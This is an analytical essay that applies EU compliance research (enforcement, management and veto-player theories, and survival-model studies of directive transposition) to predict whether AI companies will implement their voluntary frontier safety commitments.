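# Predicting Whether Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments Are Implemented: Evidence from EU Compliance Research

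## Directives, recommendations and AI safety commitments

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made voluntary public commitments on safety. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, not build or release a model at all. How could an outsider predict whether a company will carry out a new commitment of this kind?

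A few dozen companies have made AI safety commitments over three years, which is little evidence for predicting whether such commitments will be implemented. The European Union offers a longer record. For three decades, political scientists have measured which member states implement what they agreed to on time, which do so late and which do so only on paper. Most of their explanations rely on enforcement (the consequences of a breach), domestic veto players (those whose agreement a change needs), the burden of complying, and monitoring (whether anyone would find out about a breach). The comparison has to begin with the instruments themselves, because it sets laws carried out by states against promises made by companies.

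### From Brussels to practice

A directive is an EU law that binds member states to a result and leaves them to write the national rules that achieve it. Under the treaty, national authorities have "the choice of form and methods" (EUR-Lex, *Article 288*). A private firm generally has no duties under a directive until its own country has legislated.

The Whistleblower Directive, for example, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. According to the European Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers*, member states must ensure that these people have confidential reporting channels, both inside their organisation and to a public authority, that their reports are followed up, and that nobody retaliates against them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the directive on 23 October 2019 and gave member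 states until 17 December 2021 to transpose it. Transposing a directive means writing it into national law, and whether a state does so on time is assessed separately from whether it does so correctly.

The member states did badly on the first test. Only 3 of the 27 had notified complete transposition by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). Eight more did so in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. Every member state had a law by June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*.

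Many of those laws failed the second test. The directive lets whistleblowers go straight to the authorities, but the European Commission found that several states require them to report internally first. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower is supposed to prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report, but several states shifted part of that burden back to the employee. Most states made mistakes in the rules for internal channels, such as the time allowed for acknowledging a report. A large majority also went further than required and protected reports on matters outside the directive. Calling a whole country "compliant" is therefore imprecise, since the same state can exceed the requirements of one article and fall short of the next.

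Application is what authorities and firms do in practice once the national law exists. The Commission left it out of its 2024 report because it had no meaningful information yet. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) brings together the first studies. One of them, from the VoiceGuard project, rests on interviews with 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six countries. The interviewers concluded that internal channels often amount to "compliance theatre", where the channel exists but reports disappear into it. A sample of 16 whistleblowers is too small to show how common this is. Luxembourg missed the deadline by so much that the EU's Court of Justice fined it, yet 60% of the Luxembourg respondents felt protected from retaliation, against 12.5% in the other five countries. These percentages rest on a handful of people, but they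 are a reason not to infer how well a country applies the law from whether it met the deadline.

When a state does not comply, the European Commission can open an infringement proceeding. According to its *Infringement procedure*, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it may send a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply, again usually with two months to respond. It may then refer the case to the Court of Justice. A state that loses must comply with the judgment. If it does not, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a fine, as a lump sum, a daily payment or both.

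The Commission opened proceedings against 24 states over the whistleblower directive in January 2022. It then sent reasoned opinions to the 15 states listed in eucrim's *15 Member States Have Not Transposed Whistleblower's Directive*. In February 2023 it decided to refer eight states to the Court of Justice, according to Pingen's *Referral of 8 Member States to CJEU Over Protection of Whistleblowers* (2023), and it eventually brought six actions. The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against the other five in March 2025, more than three years after the deadline. The fines reported in the Court's *Five Member States are ordered to pay financial penalties* (2025) range from €375,000 for Luxembourg to €34 million for Germany. The number of states fell at every step, but these counts alone cannot show how many governments legislated because of the proceedings and how many would have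 done so anyway.

According to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*, the German government defended itself by pointing to the 2021 parliamentary elections and the need to call in the conciliation committee, which settles disputes between the two chambers of its legislature. Political scientists consider such domestic circumstances an important cause of non-compliance, although the Court does not accept them as an excuse.

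Late transposition is also easier to punish than bad drafting, and much easier to detect. The Court can fine a state in its first judgment for failing to notify any transposing measures, but if the state has passed a law with the wrong content, the Commission must normally win twice before the Court can impose a fine. The Commission catalogued errors in the whistleblower laws in 2024, but by April 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over their substance, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937*.

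A recommendation, by contrast, is an EU act that asks member states to do something without legally binding them, so ignoring it cannot lead to infringement proceedings. In 2014 the Commission recommended that states adopt at least one of three measures to make pay differences between women and men visible, aiming at the 21 states that had not yet acted. Years later, when a binding law was in preparation, more than half of member states still had no such measures, according to Eurofound's *Member States are dawdling on gender pay transparency*. The binding law, a directive, came in 2023, but in September 2026, more than three months after the deadline, 22 states had not fully transposed it, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Unlike states that ignored the recommendation, states that are late with a directive can expect a letter from the Commission setting a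 deadline for their reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes a new batch of such letters sent that same month.

### What the companies promised

In law, an AI company's voluntary commitment resembles an EU recommendation. The Biden administration announced the first large set of these commitments on 21 July 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

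The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Red-team models, with staff and with outsiders. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to learn what harm it could do.)
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and against insiders.
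4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop and deploy ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop and deploy frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

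The commitments vary widely in how easily a company could be caught breaking them. The sixth requires a public report for every significant new release within scope, so anyone can check whether one exists. Commitments to "work toward", "invest in" or "prioritise" something require only effort, and almost any effort would satisfy them. The eighth commits companies to something they would have done anyway.

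None of the eight commitments has a deadline. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a signatory that never builds such a model has few obligations. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. A larger gap, which Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that the companies promised to red-team but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have met its commitment on testing.

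The Frontier AI Safety Commitments address that gap. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies made the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices" that closely matches the eight White House commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates thereby adopted much of what had been an American list.

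The new commitments fall under three outcomes. The first is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The second outcome is that companies are accountable, which means assigning roles and resources internally. The third is that they are transparent with outsiders, including governments, about their progress.

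Two of the promises are firmer than anything in the White House text. The companies promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The second promise is the strictest they have made jointly, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether its safeguards suffice. A company may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. This is close to what lawyers call comply-or-explain, where those who depart from a non-binding rule must state why.

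The analogy with directives needs adjusting because the EU sets the result a directive must achieve and leaves member states to choose the means, whereas the companies at Seoul also kept a say in the result. Outsiders can check whether a company's framework contains thresholds, but the commitments include no standard for judging whether those thresholds are strict enough.

The document is a frontier safety framework, in which a company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Several companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. A typical framework names the dangerous capabilities the company will look for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them, covering both the security of the model weights and the conditions of release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a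 nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the frameworks call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The companies mostly said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In a later edition, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. The Seoul commitments had twenty signatories by then.

A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, whereas a member state cannot, on its own, change a directive it has to transpose. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Anyone judging whether a company kept a commitment must therefore say which version was in force at the time.

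### Publication, content and practice

A company can implement a commitment at three levels, and each has a counterpart in the life of a directive.

| Level | Question for an AI commitment | EU counterpart | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Did the promised document appear, and on time? | Timely transposition | 3 of 27 states by the deadline, all by June 2024 |
| Content | Does it contain what the company promised? | Correct transposition | Errors in many national laws, for example on the burden of proof |
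| Practice | Does the company act on it? | Application | Too early to assess in 2024; interviews published in 2026 describe channels that often exist only on paper |

Evidence is harder to obtain for each successive question in the table. The first can be answered by checking a date and the second by careful reading, but the third requires either inside access to the organisation or the organisation's own reporting. Not every commitment has all three levels. A promise to invest in cybersecurity, for example, has no document attached, so whether a company kept it can be judged only from what the company does.

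An early case shows how far companies' practice can differ from their public promises. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which preceded the Seoul summit, four major developers made a public and fairly clear promise to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had still not given the agreed access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to do the testing. A scorecard of public promises would have given all four full marks. Politico's report covers only about the first six months, so it cannot show whether a company was slow or never meant to comply.

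That case came to light because the promise was made to a government body, which knew what it had not received. Most of the Seoul commitments have no such recipient. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed a partial remedy in which a company would state, before a large training run, how much computing power it expects to use, how capable it expects the model to be, which teams will evaluate it and how many weeks they will have. The company would publish some of this and share the more sensitive parts only with governments. After release, outsiders could compare the forecast with what the company did. The Seoul text does not require this. Companies promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets to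 a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

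## Theories of why commitments are kept or broken

Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about why states break their commitments. The debate began with treaties on arms, trade and pollution, and researchers later applied it to EU directives. Enforcement theorists hold that states break commitments when they benefit more from breaking them than from keeping them. Management theorists hold that most states intend to comply, and that failures result from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. Other researchers point to domestic politics, to how much change a rule requires, or to whether the state accepts the rule as right.

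### Enforcement

Enforcement theorists treat a state as a rational actor that weighs the cost of complying against the cost of a breach. On this view, as Tallberg (2002) explains in *Paths to Compliance*, a state can have good reasons to sign an agreement and none to carry it out, because it may value the act of signing more than the content of the rules. The logic fits in one line. An actor keeps a commitment when

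C < B + p(F + L)

where C is the cost of keeping it, B the benefit of keeping it anyway, p the chance that someone detects a breach, F the penalty and L the loss of reputation.

Suppose that keeping a commitment costs 100 and brings a benefit of 20, while a detected breach costs 50 in penalties and 150 in reputation. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the benefit of keeping the commitment plus the expected loss avoided is 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 80. This is less than 100, so the actor breaks the commitment. If the chance is 0.5, the total is 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, and the actor keeps it. The break-even chance is 0.4, so better monitoring alone changes the outcome in this example.

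Where no law applies, F is zero, and this actor complies only if the chance of detection exceeds about 0.53. A voluntary commitment can therefore hold without a legal penalty if a breach would seriously damage the actor's reputation and would probably be detected. If F and L are both zero, monitoring achieves nothing. The chance of detection, p, is the least studied part of the formula. Dai notes that scholars credited international institutions with supplying the information that makes reputation effective, but made little effort to specify how the institutions supply it.

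Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the enforcement theory its best-known form in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Their central concept is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two states that each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them by the same amount. Both gain if both cut, but each can gain more by cheating until the other retaliates by suspending the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

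Oil pollution at sea is one of the main cases Downs and colleagues discuss. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. From 1978, a new convention required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, since a port could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. But the new rule also made breaches much easier to detect, because an inspector can check a tank in port more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The probability of detection (p) and the penalty (F) rose at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

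### Management

The formula assumes that the actor can comply and knows what the rule requires. Chayes and Chayes (1993, *On Compliance*) argue that these assumptions often fail. They start from the premise that states generally tend to comply. They acknowledge that this premise and the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them, are both assumptions that no statistic could prove.

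Chayes and Chayes find it plausible partly because governments have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation. Following the rule becomes the default, and an official who proposes to violate it has to persuade everyone else. They add that a treaty reflects the interests of the states that spent years negotiating it. When breaches are endemic, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain failed to reflect the interests of those who had to live under it.

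They trace most breaches to three causes:

- **Ambiguity.** World trade rules prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. Whether this broke the rules was open to argument.
- **Lack of capacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help.
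- **Time.** Large changes take years, so a snapshot can mislead. The Whistleblower Directive would look like a near-total failure to anyone who checked only on the day of the deadline.

Raising the penalty does little about any of these causes. A fine doesn't give a ministry the staff it needs to draft a law. Management theorists therefore recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, and transparency. They also accept some non-compliance as normal. For example, drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the police mostly let them, because the aim is to keep speeding within acceptable bounds.

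The management theory is weakest where capable states break clear rules. Downs and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Both navies could have built smaller ships, and a limit on tonnage is hard to misread. Chayes and Chayes accept that deliberate violations happen, and that some governments sign human rights treaties with little intention of honouring them, but they consider such cases infrequent.

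### What a high compliance rate can hide

Management theorists could point out that states mostly complied with treaties that had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues do not dispute this, but argue that the compliance reflects which treaties states choose to make.

Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends concerts, counts the mistakes and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier music, so she can learn little from the number of mistakes unless she also knows how hard the pieces were. Similarly, governments that cannot or will not enforce an agreement may write one that requires little. In the formula, if C is barely above B, almost any p, F and L will be enough, and compliance will be high whether or not enforcement matters.

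Several famous agreements required little of the states that signed them. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet arms limitation talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where agreements became more demanding, enforcement tended to become stronger too. Under the old trade regime, a state could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed to remove more trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, in which retaliation is authorised unless every member objects.

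Chayes and Chayes had anticipated part of this objection three years earlier. They accepted that states sometimes settle for a vague agreement because they doubt that anyone would comply with a strict one, but they saw this as a sensible way to begin. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by then. On this view, a shallow commitment starts a process in which the parties tighten their obligations as knowledge and trust grow.

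The dispute is therefore about whether commitments can become deep without stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that this sometimes happens, as with the treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War, although they wonder how deep those cuts were, given that the Soviet system had collapsed. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. As they acknowledge, the selection argument shows only that a compliance rate cannot settle whether enforcement works unless one also knows how much each commitment demanded. That is a good reason not to weight every item equally when scoring AI companies, since the White House list includes promises both to secure model weights and to use AI for society's greatest challenges.

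### Combining the two in the EU

Tallberg argues that enforcement and management work better together than alone, and that the EU shows how with what he calls a "management-enforcement ladder". On the lower rungs, EU funds help states pay for adjustment, new members get extra time, and the European Commission issues guidance on unclear rules. If the Commission suspects a breach, it first consults the government informally, which resolves cases that arose from misunderstanding. Formal infringement proceedings and bad publicity come next, then the threat of a fine. Citizens and companies add pressure because they can sue their own governments in national courts.

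Few EU infringement cases reach the Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 letters of formal notice to twelve member states. It followed up 38% of them with a reasoned opinion and referred 11% to the Court. The share referred ranged from 3% for Denmark to 20% for Italy. Tallberg concludes that breaches of EU law are fairly common but seldom last.

These figures are consistent with his argument but don't prove it, because they cover only the breaches that the Commission detected and don't show why a government complied. In a letter of formal notice, the Commission threatens a government but also explains exactly what it thinks is wrong with the country's law. A case closed after such a letter could therefore support either the enforcement theory or the management theory.

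### Veto players

A government may want to comply and have the means to do so, but still fail to get the law through parliament. Enforcement and management theorists, however, often treat a state as a single actor. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. He argues that change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart and when each is more united internally.

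For example, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures legal protection of whistleblowers, where 0 is no protection and 10 is full protection. The current law is at 2, and a new directive requires 7. Each party has a preferred point on the scale and accepts any law that is closer to that point than the current law is.

- **One veto player.** A party that prefers 8 governs alone. It is 6 away from the current law and only 1 away from the directive, so it passes a law at 7.
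- **Two veto players.** The party now needs a coalition partner that prefers 4. The partner is 2 away from the current law, so it accepts only laws between 2 and 6, and it blocks 7. The most the coalition can pass is a law just short of 6, which would not transpose the directive correctly.
- **Three veto players.** A third party that prefers 1 joins the coalition. It accepts only laws between 0 and 2, and the partner accepts nothing below 2, so the law cannot change at all.

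Tsebelis uses "winset" for the set of policies that can defeat the existing policy. In the example, the winset shrinks as players join, until it is empty.

Veto players make a commitment harder to carry out at first but also harder to abandon later. Suppose the coalition of two settles on a law at 5. After an election, a party that prefers 1 becomes the main governing party, but it needs the same partner. Alone, it would cut protection to 1. The partner prefers 4, only 1 away from the law, so it accepts nothing outside the range from 3 to 5. The new government can therefore weaken the law to just above 3 but cannot restore the old one. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad, since that depends on what one thinks of the existing policy.

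Enforcement can change the partner's choice. The partner that blocked the directive was 2 units away from the current law and 3 units away from the law the directive required. If a fine for keeping the current law is worse for the partner than one more unit of distance, it will prefer to comply. Penalties and veto players therefore interact, and a study that measures only one of them may misjudge its effect.

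It is hard to tell who holds a veto. Ganghof (2003) lists this among the main problems of veto player research, because scholars must separate real veto players from actors who merely have influence. Who holds a veto can also depend on the procedure. Giuliani notes in *Compliance with EU norms* that Italy transposes through ordinary legislation, which gives parties and chambers a chance to cause delay, while in France the executive can adopt some measures by itself. This may be one reason why statistical tests of veto players have produced mixed results, as Toshkov (2009) found in his review of them in *Between politics and administration*.

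### Misfit

A government can implement one directive early and the next late, even with the same parliament and coalition. One explanation is misfit, the gap between what a rule requires and what those it applies to already do. A state whose law already protects whistleblowers may only need to amend a few clauses, while one without such protection has to write a statute, set up an authority and overcome employers' objections.

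Misfit resembles the depth of cooperation, but misfit compares a rule with current practice, while depth compares it with what the actor would have done without the rule. Companies that had begun to abandon ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, had a large misfit with the Montreal Protocol, but it required little beyond what they already planned. Misfit is easier to measure, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, but it will overstate the burden on actors who were already changing their practices.

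The enforcement formula can also include misfit, as part of C. Sedelmeier (2009) describes adjustment costs as a key factor for the enforcement school. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 had a good compliance record after joining, although both theories gave reasons to expect a poor one. On Sedelmeier's account, the enforcement school might have expected poor compliance because these countries had no part in writing the existing EU law, and so no chance to reduce the cost of adapting to it. The management school might have expected it because their administrative capacity was limited.

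### Persuasion and legitimacy

*Compliance after Conditionality* considers one possible reason for that good record, which is that years of monitoring before accession had socialised the new members to see compliance as normal. This explanation fits what Zaelke and Higdon (2006), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, call a logic of appropriateness, in which an actor asks what someone in its position ought to do and follows a rule because it accepts the content or respects the way the rule was made. They distinguish this from a logic of consequences, in which an actor asks what it will gain or lose.

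Chayes and Chayes see the care that governments take over the wording of treaties as evidence of a sense of obligation. This care would make little sense if nobody expected the words to bind, but a government that feared only retaliation would choose its words just as carefully. Their account of the Cuban missile crisis is stronger evidence. State Department lawyers advised that the United States could not lawfully use force without the approval of the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes claim only that this advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine rather than an air strike.

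Concerns about legitimacy can also hinder compliance with a rule. Toshkov recounts Dimitrova and Rhinard's study of Slovakia, where the government took more than two and a half years to prepare a law transposing EU anti-discrimination rules. The Constitutional Court then found the law unconstitutional. Dimitrova and Rhinard attribute the delay to a conflict between the EU's idea of equal treatment and the one in Slovakia's constitution. A veto player theorist could explain the same events differently, because the court used its power to strike the law down.

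Persuasion is also hard to separate from reputation. A government that complies to avoid embarrassment is still weighing consequences, so the embarrassment is part of L. Simmons points out that scholars who stress shared norms hardly rule out coercion as a way of spreading them. The clearest sign of persuasion would be an actor keeping a burdensome commitment when nobody could discover a breach, but such cases are by definition hard to observe.

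### Predictions that separate the theories

All of these theories can explain after the fact why a state transposed a directive late, but they predict different outcomes when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Theory | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Capable actors break clear, costly rules when detection is unlikely or penalties are low, and comply when either rises | Breaches continue at the same rate after monitoring and penalties increase |
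| Management | Breaches fall when actors receive help, time or clearer rules, although penalties stay the same | Most breaches involve clear rules and well-resourced actors |
| Veto players | Systems with many, widely separated veto players are slow to adopt a required change and slow to reverse it | Systems that are slow to adopt changes reverse them quickly |
| Misfit | The same actor is early with rules close to its existing practice and late with distant ones | An actor's delays bear no relation to how much each rule demands |
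| Persuasion | Actors keep costly rules that they consider legitimate even when nobody is checking | Compliance collapses once monitoring stops |

The enforcement and misfit theories are the hardest to tell apart because both predict more breaches of demanding rules. If actors respond to incentives, a large enough penalty should narrow the gap in breaches between demanding rules and easy ones. If the delay comes from the amount of law to rewrite, the gap should remain after penalties rise. Testing this requires data on many rules of varying difficulty, from before and after a change in penalties.

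## Statistical studies of how directives become national law

EU directives are useful for testing these theories because there are many of them and they vary in difficulty. Every government receives the same text, usually with the same deadline, and must notify the European Commission of the national measures it has taken. Political scientists treat each pairing of a directive with a member state as a separate case, so 100 directives in 15 states yield 1,500 cases. They record when the state acted and look for features of the directive or the state that correlate with delay.

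### Dating a transposition

König and Luetgert (2008), in *Troubles with Transposition?*, assembled one of the largest datasets, covering about 1,590 directives from 1986 to 2002 in fifteen member states. They took their dates from CELEX, then the EU's legal database. In 45% of the 17,112 cases with usable data, every measure the state reported met the deadline. In 39%, at least one measure was late, and in 16%, the state had reported nothing.

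These percentages depend on what counts as the date of transposition, because the database does not record when a state finished. Austria notified 92 measures for a single directive. Kaeding (2008), in *Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead*, used the date of the first measure, which makes states that start early and finish late look more punctual than they are. König and Luetgert counted a state as late if even one measure came after the deadline, which makes states that keep adding to their laws look less punctual than they are. They also ignored delays within the calendar year of the deadline, so a state with a January deadline could act in December and still count as on time.

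A notification can also arrive long after the law it describes. In 2004 the Commission listed 360 directives that the Czech Republic had not transposed, and a year later it listed 57. Toshkov attributes most of the original backlog to missing notifications rather than missing laws. Kaeding checked the EU database against national ones, found that 80% of the entries matched, and filled in the rest from the national records.

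The statistical evidence is mostly about whether countries transposed directives on time. Judging whether they did so correctly takes a lawyer who knows both the directive and the national legal system, which is hard to arrange for thousands of cases. *How Robust Are Compliance Findings?* (Angelova, Dannwolf and König, 2012) examined 37 published studies of compliance with directives. Five dealt with correct transposition, and only one of those was statistical.

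Some researchers count infringement proceedings instead. These cover incorrect laws and bad application as well as lateness, but they also reflect the Commission's choices about whom to pursue. In a model by Koenig and Maeder (2014), the Commission holds back when too few other member states would support it, because it is then less likely to succeed. If the model is right, infringement counts will be too low for directives that many governments dislike. The two sources agree fairly well on simple failures to notify. König and Luetgert found a strong correlation between gaps in their database and the Commission's formal letters about missing notifications.

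### Survival models and hazard ratios

Many of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The studies measure the time from when the EU adopts a directive to when a state transposes it, so shorter times are better, unlike in medicine. The main quantity is the hazard, which is the share of open cases that states transpose in a given period. If 200 cases are open at the start of a month and states transpose 20 of them during it, the hazard for that month is 10%.

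The main advantage of a survival model is that it can include cases where transposition is unfinished when the data end. It counts each one as taking at least as long as the period observed. Leaving these cases out would make states look faster than they are, because the slowest cases would be missing.

König and Luetgert found that the share of cases with late measures fell from over 50% for directives published in 1990 to roughly 13% for those published in 2002. Some of this improvement may be real, but the figures are not enough to determine how much. König and Luetgert collected their data in November 2004, and deadlines come on average two years after adoption. A directive from 2002 with a deadline in 2004 could not yet have a late measure by their definition.

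The most common version is the Cox model, in which the hazard at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the hazard for a case in which every x is zero, and each x is a feature such as the number of veto players. The researcher estimates the coefficients b from the data. Raising x₁ by one multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁), and this multiplier is the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means faster transposition, and a ratio below 1 means slower.

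Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard ratio for each additional veto player is 0.8. In a month when a state with one veto player has a 10% chance of transposing, a similar state with two has a chance of about 8%, and one with three about 6.4%. If 60% of states with one veto player transpose by the deadline, 40% miss it. Under the model, the share of similar states with two veto players that miss it is 0.4 to the power of 0.8, or 48%. The share on time therefore falls from 60% to 52%, which is a smaller drop than the 20% the ratio might suggest, and the ratio does not mean that 20% of states never transpose.

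The Cox model also assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout, whether the deadline is a year away or passed three years ago. Kaeding's results give reason to doubt this, because he found that the factors behind delays of a few weeks or months differ from those behind delays of years.

Steunenberg and Toshkov (2009) fitted a Cox model to four directives that they expected to cause difficulty, in all 27 member states at the time, which gives at most 108 cases. Luetgert and Dannwolf, in *Mixing Methods* (2009), used the same family of models on 1,192 directives in nine states. König and Luetgert avoided survival analysis because it requires a single date for each transposition. They sorted cases into early, on time and late, and used a two-step model to estimate whether a state notifies anything and, if it does, how punctual it is. Kaeding, who studied 67 transport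 directives in nine states, also used categories: on time, up to six months late, and more than six months late. About half of the national measures in his data were late, most of them by more than six months. The longest delay was 251 weeks, for a Greek measure on boatmasters' certificates.

### Misfit

Large datasets seldom include a good measure of misfit, because someone would have to compare each directive with each state's existing law. Steunenberg and Toshkov could do this because they studied only four directives, and they found that legal fit was a significant factor in how soon states transposed them.

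König and Luetgert counted the national measures that a state notified for a directive, reasoning that more measures mean more work. In their model, one additional measure raises the chance of delay from 50% to about 57%. They acknowledge that the count does not measure how far the directive departs from existing law. They classify a state as late if even one measure is late, so a state that notifies five measures has five opportunities to be late. Some of the association would therefore appear even if the amount of work made no difference.

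### Veto players

Kaeding found that domestic opposition is associated with delay, as did König and Luetgert, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how they measured it.

Kaeding counted the actors who had to agree on each measure. Most member states transpose directives largely by ministerial order or government decree, without parliament, so a standard index of parties in parliament would miss most of the bargaining. For an order he counted the ministries involved, and for a bill he used Tsebelis's index of legislative veto players. Each additional actor raised the odds of a delay of more than six months, relative to being on time, by about 31%, so four more would nearly triple them. The number of actors made no significant difference to shorter delays.

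König and Luetgert used election manifestos to measure how far apart the parties in parliament were. An increase of one standard deviation in this distance raises the chance of delay from 50% to about 51%. The effect was statistically significant, but with more than 14,000 cases, even an effect too small to matter in practice can be.

They also reported that federal states transpose directives later, but this finding is based on only three countries, Austria, Finland and Sweden. The model has a separate term for each of the other twelve, which absorbs any lasting difference between countries such as Germany and Greece. Because a country's federalism score does not change over the period, these terms also absorb any effect of federalism in those twelve countries.

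König and Luetgert contradict themselves on whether involving parliament delays transposition. Their abstract links greater use of parliamentary legislation to delay, but the coefficient in their results has the opposite sign, so their discussion treats the hypothesis as unconfirmed. Taken at face value, the coefficient means that a state that transposes entirely through parliament has a 43% chance of being late, compared with 50% for a state that never uses parliament. Steunenberg and Toshkov found that periods without a functioning government did not lengthen transposition in the four directives they studied, which also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on political obstacles.

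### Disagreement and discretion

A government that opposed a directive in Brussels has a motive to delay turning it into national law. How it can act on that motive depends on discretion, the amount of choice the directive leaves to member states.

Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, studied both infringements and delays. Infringements were more likely when a state disagreed with the content of a directive and the directive left it little discretion. Greater discretion, however, tended to lead to longer delays. Whether discretion appears to improve or worsen compliance therefore depends on which of the two a study measures.

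Kaeding suggests that discretion causes delays by giving ministries more to argue about. He found six issues open to interpretation in a directive on access to railway tracks. Even two options for each would allow 64 different laws. In his data, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of provisions that grant discretion raised the odds of a short delay by about 43%, but the effect on long delays was not statistically significant. This would make sense if officials need extra weeks, but seldom extra years, to settle the options.

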